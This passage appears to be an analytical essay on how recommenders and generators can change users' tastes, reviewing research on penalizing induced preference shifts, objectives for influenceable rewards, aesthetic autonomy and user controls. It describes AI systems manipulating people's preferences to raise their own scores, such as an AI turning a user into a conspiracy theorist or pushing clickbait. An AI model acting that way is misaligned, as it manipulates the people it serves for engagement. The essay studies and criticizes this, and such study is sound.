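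A company could also compare a person's taste with what it would have become without the system. This test would wrongly penalize a streaming service that introduces a teenager to Malian guitar music he loves for life, when he would otherwise have grown up on the country hits played by his town's only radio station. The more the service broadened his taste, the worse it would score. His taste would have been influenced without the service too, since someone chose the station's playlist.

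None of these tests is enough alone, but they work as warning signs. Jazz lessons raise little concern when an adult signs up for them, knows what they are for and is glad of them later. The fantasy portraits are more worrying because nobody asked for the change or knew about it, and the company profits from it.

### Penalizing changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to quantify how people's preferences under a recommender differ from what they would have been without it. They wanted companies to be able to forecast these changes before launching the system.

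The forecast uses records of what users saw and what they picked. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her record. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the researchers check it against her next choice. They assume, much as in Bai and colleagues' formula, that people are more likely to pick items that match their preferences, and they train the network until its estimates make the real choices probable. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program takes a list of recommendations from it, simulates the user's pick, adds both to her record and estimates her preferences again. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

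Carroll and colleagues flag preference changes that are far from two "safe shifts", which are developments they more or less trust, rather than trying to define a bad change. In one safe shift, preferences stay where they started. In the other, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

They measure the distance from a safe shift by how differently the two tastes value what the user picks. If a woman picks a jazz track that she now values at 9 but would have valued at 4 with her starting taste, it adds 5 to the distance. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of her picks' values by her current taste, her starting taste and the taste she would have had with random recommendations.

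The researchers tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy. The short-sighted recommenders in the table maximize the value of only the next pick, while the long-term ones plan over a whole series of picks.

| Recommender | Value by current taste | Value by starting taste | Value by taste under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
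| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users' picks had about zero value when judged by their starting taste. With the penalty, it kept users much closer to both safe shifts, and engagement fell by about 30%, a drop Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Its high sum is expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum.

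A company couldn't train on people's true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the network's forecasts. The penalty still helped: the true sum was 15.5 with it and 3.4 without it. But the network estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.2, about twice the true figure. A company that relied on the forecast would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated how poorly the unpenalized one performed.

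None of this shows that the method works on real people, whose tastes may change in more complicated ways. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing its users' tastes, so the results can't show how often this is true of real recommenders.

Random recommendations aren't neutral either. In the simulation, they moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. Random pictures from an image generator would tend to show whatever is most common in its training data. The penalty also applies to changes that users ask for. If a user wanted help learning to enjoy jazz, the system would lose points for helping her.

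### Which taste should a system try to please?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an AI should maximize when it can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In their mathematical model, a person has several possible states of mind, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to another. Each state has its own reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does. They compare eight objectives for the AI.

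| What the AI maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Scores by the person's taste at each moment | The AI gains by making the taste easier to please |
| Scores by the taste at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Scores by the taste at the start | The AI works against later changes of mind |
| Scores by the taste the person would have had without the AI | The AI doesn't help anyone develop beyond that taste, and may still gain from unwanted influence |
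| Scores at each moment, as long as the taste develops as it would have without the AI | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The next score only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Scores by one taste that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person's taste |
| Only what every possible taste of the person likes at least as much as having no AI | Often the AI can do nothing |

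In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob scores this at −100 before he is converted and at 100 afterward. An AI that adds up the scores Bob would give at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Judging the AI by a person's starting taste seems to avoid this, because the AI gets no credit for new preferences. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company learned his preferences and later gave up those beliefs, the AI would try to change him back. Asking him again every few months might not help, since by then he could say that he wants to stay as he is.

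Going by a person's starting taste can also lead the AI to change them for the worse. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. If the AI goes by his starting preferences, it should push him into that life and keep him there.

Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. It removes influence that is rewarded only after a long time, but it also gives the AI less reason to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later.

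### A rock fan who wants to learn jazz

Suppose a rock fan who always rates rock 6 out of 10 asks a music generator to help her learn to enjoy jazz. She would rate jazz 3 for the first ten sessions and 8 after that. She would rate ambient music, which she never asked for, 3 for the first ten sessions and 9 after that. The table adds up her ratings over 30 sessions, using two of the objectives.

| What the generator makes | Total by her taste at the start | Total by her taste at each moment |
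|---|---|---|
| Rock | 180 | 180 |
| Jazz | 90 | 190 |
| Ambient | 90 | 210 |

If we judge by her starting taste, the generator should make rock forever, so she never learns to enjoy jazz. If we judge by her taste at each moment, jazz beats rock, but ambient beats both, so the generator should turn her into an ambient fan. Over 15 sessions, rock would win by either standard, because the later ratings wouldn't have time to make up for the early ones.

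Her request makes no difference to any of these totals. The company could respect what Callard calls aspiration by giving jazz extra points because she wants to learn it. But if the extra points never expired, the generator might keep making jazz even if she turned out to hate it, like the unhappy poet. Someone would still have to decide how long her request counts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a wish to have different preferences.

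The 2024 paper also partly responds to the 2022 one. It criticizes using people's "natural" development as the standard, because this gives up on helping them improve on it. Its proposed alternative, in the last row of the table of objectives, protects every possible version of a person but would often prevent the AI from doing anything. The paper's examples are very small, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real service. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

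### Finding things out for oneself

Another view is that a change in taste matters less than whether the person still does her own looking and thinking. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people should reach aesthetic judgments through their own abilities, even when an expert's judgment is more reliable. He compares appreciating art to playing a game. Players try to win, but often the point is to play. Similarly, people try to judge art correctly, but the point is to work out the judgment themselves, so taking it from an expert misses the point, like looking up the answer to a puzzle.

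Nguyen gives the example of Brandon, who follows the audio guide in every museum. Brandon looks only at the paintings and details it mentions, and accepts its judgments only once he can see what it means. So his judgments are first-hand and often good, but he never decides what to look at. Nguyen doesn't mind audio guides as a starting point, but he objects to a whole aesthetic life that never gets beyond them.

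A user who only chooses between the two pictures a generator offers is a bit like Brandon, although she does decide for herself which is better. By this standard, a generator that gets her started on jazz is fine, but one that stops her from exploring could harm her even if her taste doesn't change.

In a reply titled *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, Riggle points out that taking someone's word that an album is good can lead to more engagement, because people then go and listen to it. If engagement is what matters, it is not clear why people shouldn't form aesthetic judgments this way. Riggle sees appreciation as a social practice in which people use and improve their abilities together. This suggests a different worry about personalized generators, because a user may enjoy exploring pictures that nobody else will ever see and so have nobody to discuss them with.

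The philosopher Anthony Cross argues that relying too much on streaming recommendations reduces autonomy, exploration and even satisfaction, because the recommendations favor content that is immediately attractive and keeps people using the platform. *Contingent Discoverability* (2026) uses a survey of 1,501 people to challenge the assumption that algorithms largely override users' autonomy, and describes browsing and searching as distinct ways of finding things. Both could be right, since people may choose to search for things that the platform has taught them to like.

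### What if she is satisfied?

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms in response to the options available. The usual example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If a user stops wanting woodcuts because a generator has gotten worse at making them, she has adapted in much the same way, and she may be perfectly happy.

Someone who cares most about satisfaction would see no problem here, because the person whose taste changed gets what she wants and enjoys it. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This is plausible in ordinary cases. An opera lover who moves to a town without an opera house and comes to love its choir isn't fooling herself.

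*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change what their reasons mean. For example, a user who always wanted original pictures might start calling small variations "original" because that is what she gets. The argument wouldn't apply to someone who simply lost interest in woodcuts.

Who limited the options, and why, seems more important. The town can't easily build an opera house, so learning to love the choir makes the best of a real constraint. A company could keep its generator good at woodcuts, but it may save money if users stop asking for them. The user's satisfaction still counts, but it is poor evidence that the company treated her well.

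### Offering variety on purpose

The best evidence on deliberate variety comes from Porcaro and colleagues' experiment with electronic music. Variety made people more curious but not reliably more open to the genre. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened the full playlist, compared with 9 in the trance group. Some people in the varied group opened it even after sessions that the group mostly disliked, which did not happen in the trance group.

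Porcaro et al. (2022), in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*, held focus groups with listeners and concluded that varied recommendations can lead people to notice nuances in music they didn't know or viewed negatively. This fits the curiosity result, although focus groups can't show that anyone's taste changed.

A company that judges variety too soon might drop it. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a mathematical model by a researcher named Knight, in which a short-sighted system controls all exposure to art. According to the article, algorithms usually test content over weeks or months, whereas tastes develop over ten or twenty years. The model had no human participants, but this mismatch still matters for any style that people dislike at first.

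### Asking people what they want to like

A system could also ask users what they would ideally choose. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this with news articles. They had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read various articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained programs on these ratings to predict both preferences for new people.

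In the main experiment, some of the 6,488 participants were recommended the article they would actually most want to read, and others the one they would ideally want to read. The results below are for the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed. All rows except the first use seven-point scales.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
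| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People valued the ideal recommendations more even though they enjoyed them less. That is encouraging for the rock fan, who will have to listen to some jazz she doesn't like yet. But each person read only one article, so the experiment can't show whether people come to enjoy what they ideally want. News also differs from art because a dull article can still be useful.

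People may not know what they want, either. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often can't explain their preferences, and recommends using stated preferences alongside behavior.

### Visible profiles and a reset button

Brown argues that users should be able to control recommenders and understand why they see particular recommendations. Control would help because clicks and viewing times are ambiguous evidence of what people want.

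Explanations also matter because people draw conclusions about themselves from recommendations. In one of Brown's examples, a bisexual man sees a lot of LGBTQ+ content and decides that he must behave like other members of that community, when he may be seeing it because of the neighborhood he lives in. A user who keeps getting gloomy pictures might conclude that she has gloomy taste and start choosing accordingly. If she could see her profile, she might find that it is based on a few pictures she made for a funeral.

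Brown argues for such controls but doesn't test them. The closest evidence he cites is an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people limit their own screen time. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people, then, will use a control that helps them act as they want to. But limiting phone time is simpler than correcting a taste profile, and the experiment didn't measure taste.

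More fundamentally, a reset button doesn't undo any change in the user's taste, so her next 40 ratings may rebuild much the same profile.

### Testing with works from outside

A company could check for such changes by occasionally asking users to choose between works that its system neither made nor selected. Suppose a woman sees 40 pairs of human-made pictures, each pair containing a watercolor and a woodcut, and picks the watercolor in 60% of them. A year later she picks it in 70%. Chance alone typically makes two such tests differ by about 11 percentage points, so the increase is very weak evidence that her taste has changed.

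The test is much more precise for large groups. If 1,000 users and 1,000 similar people who didn't use the generator each took it twice, the same noise would typically move the difference between the groups by only about half a percentage point. The company could then detect an average shift of a few points, although changes in opposite directions could still cancel out.

The case for these tests comes from arithmetic, not from a trial showing that they protect anyone. They can show a change, but not whether users wanted it. To learn that, the company would have to ask users, ideally while showing them examples of what they used to choose and what they choose now.
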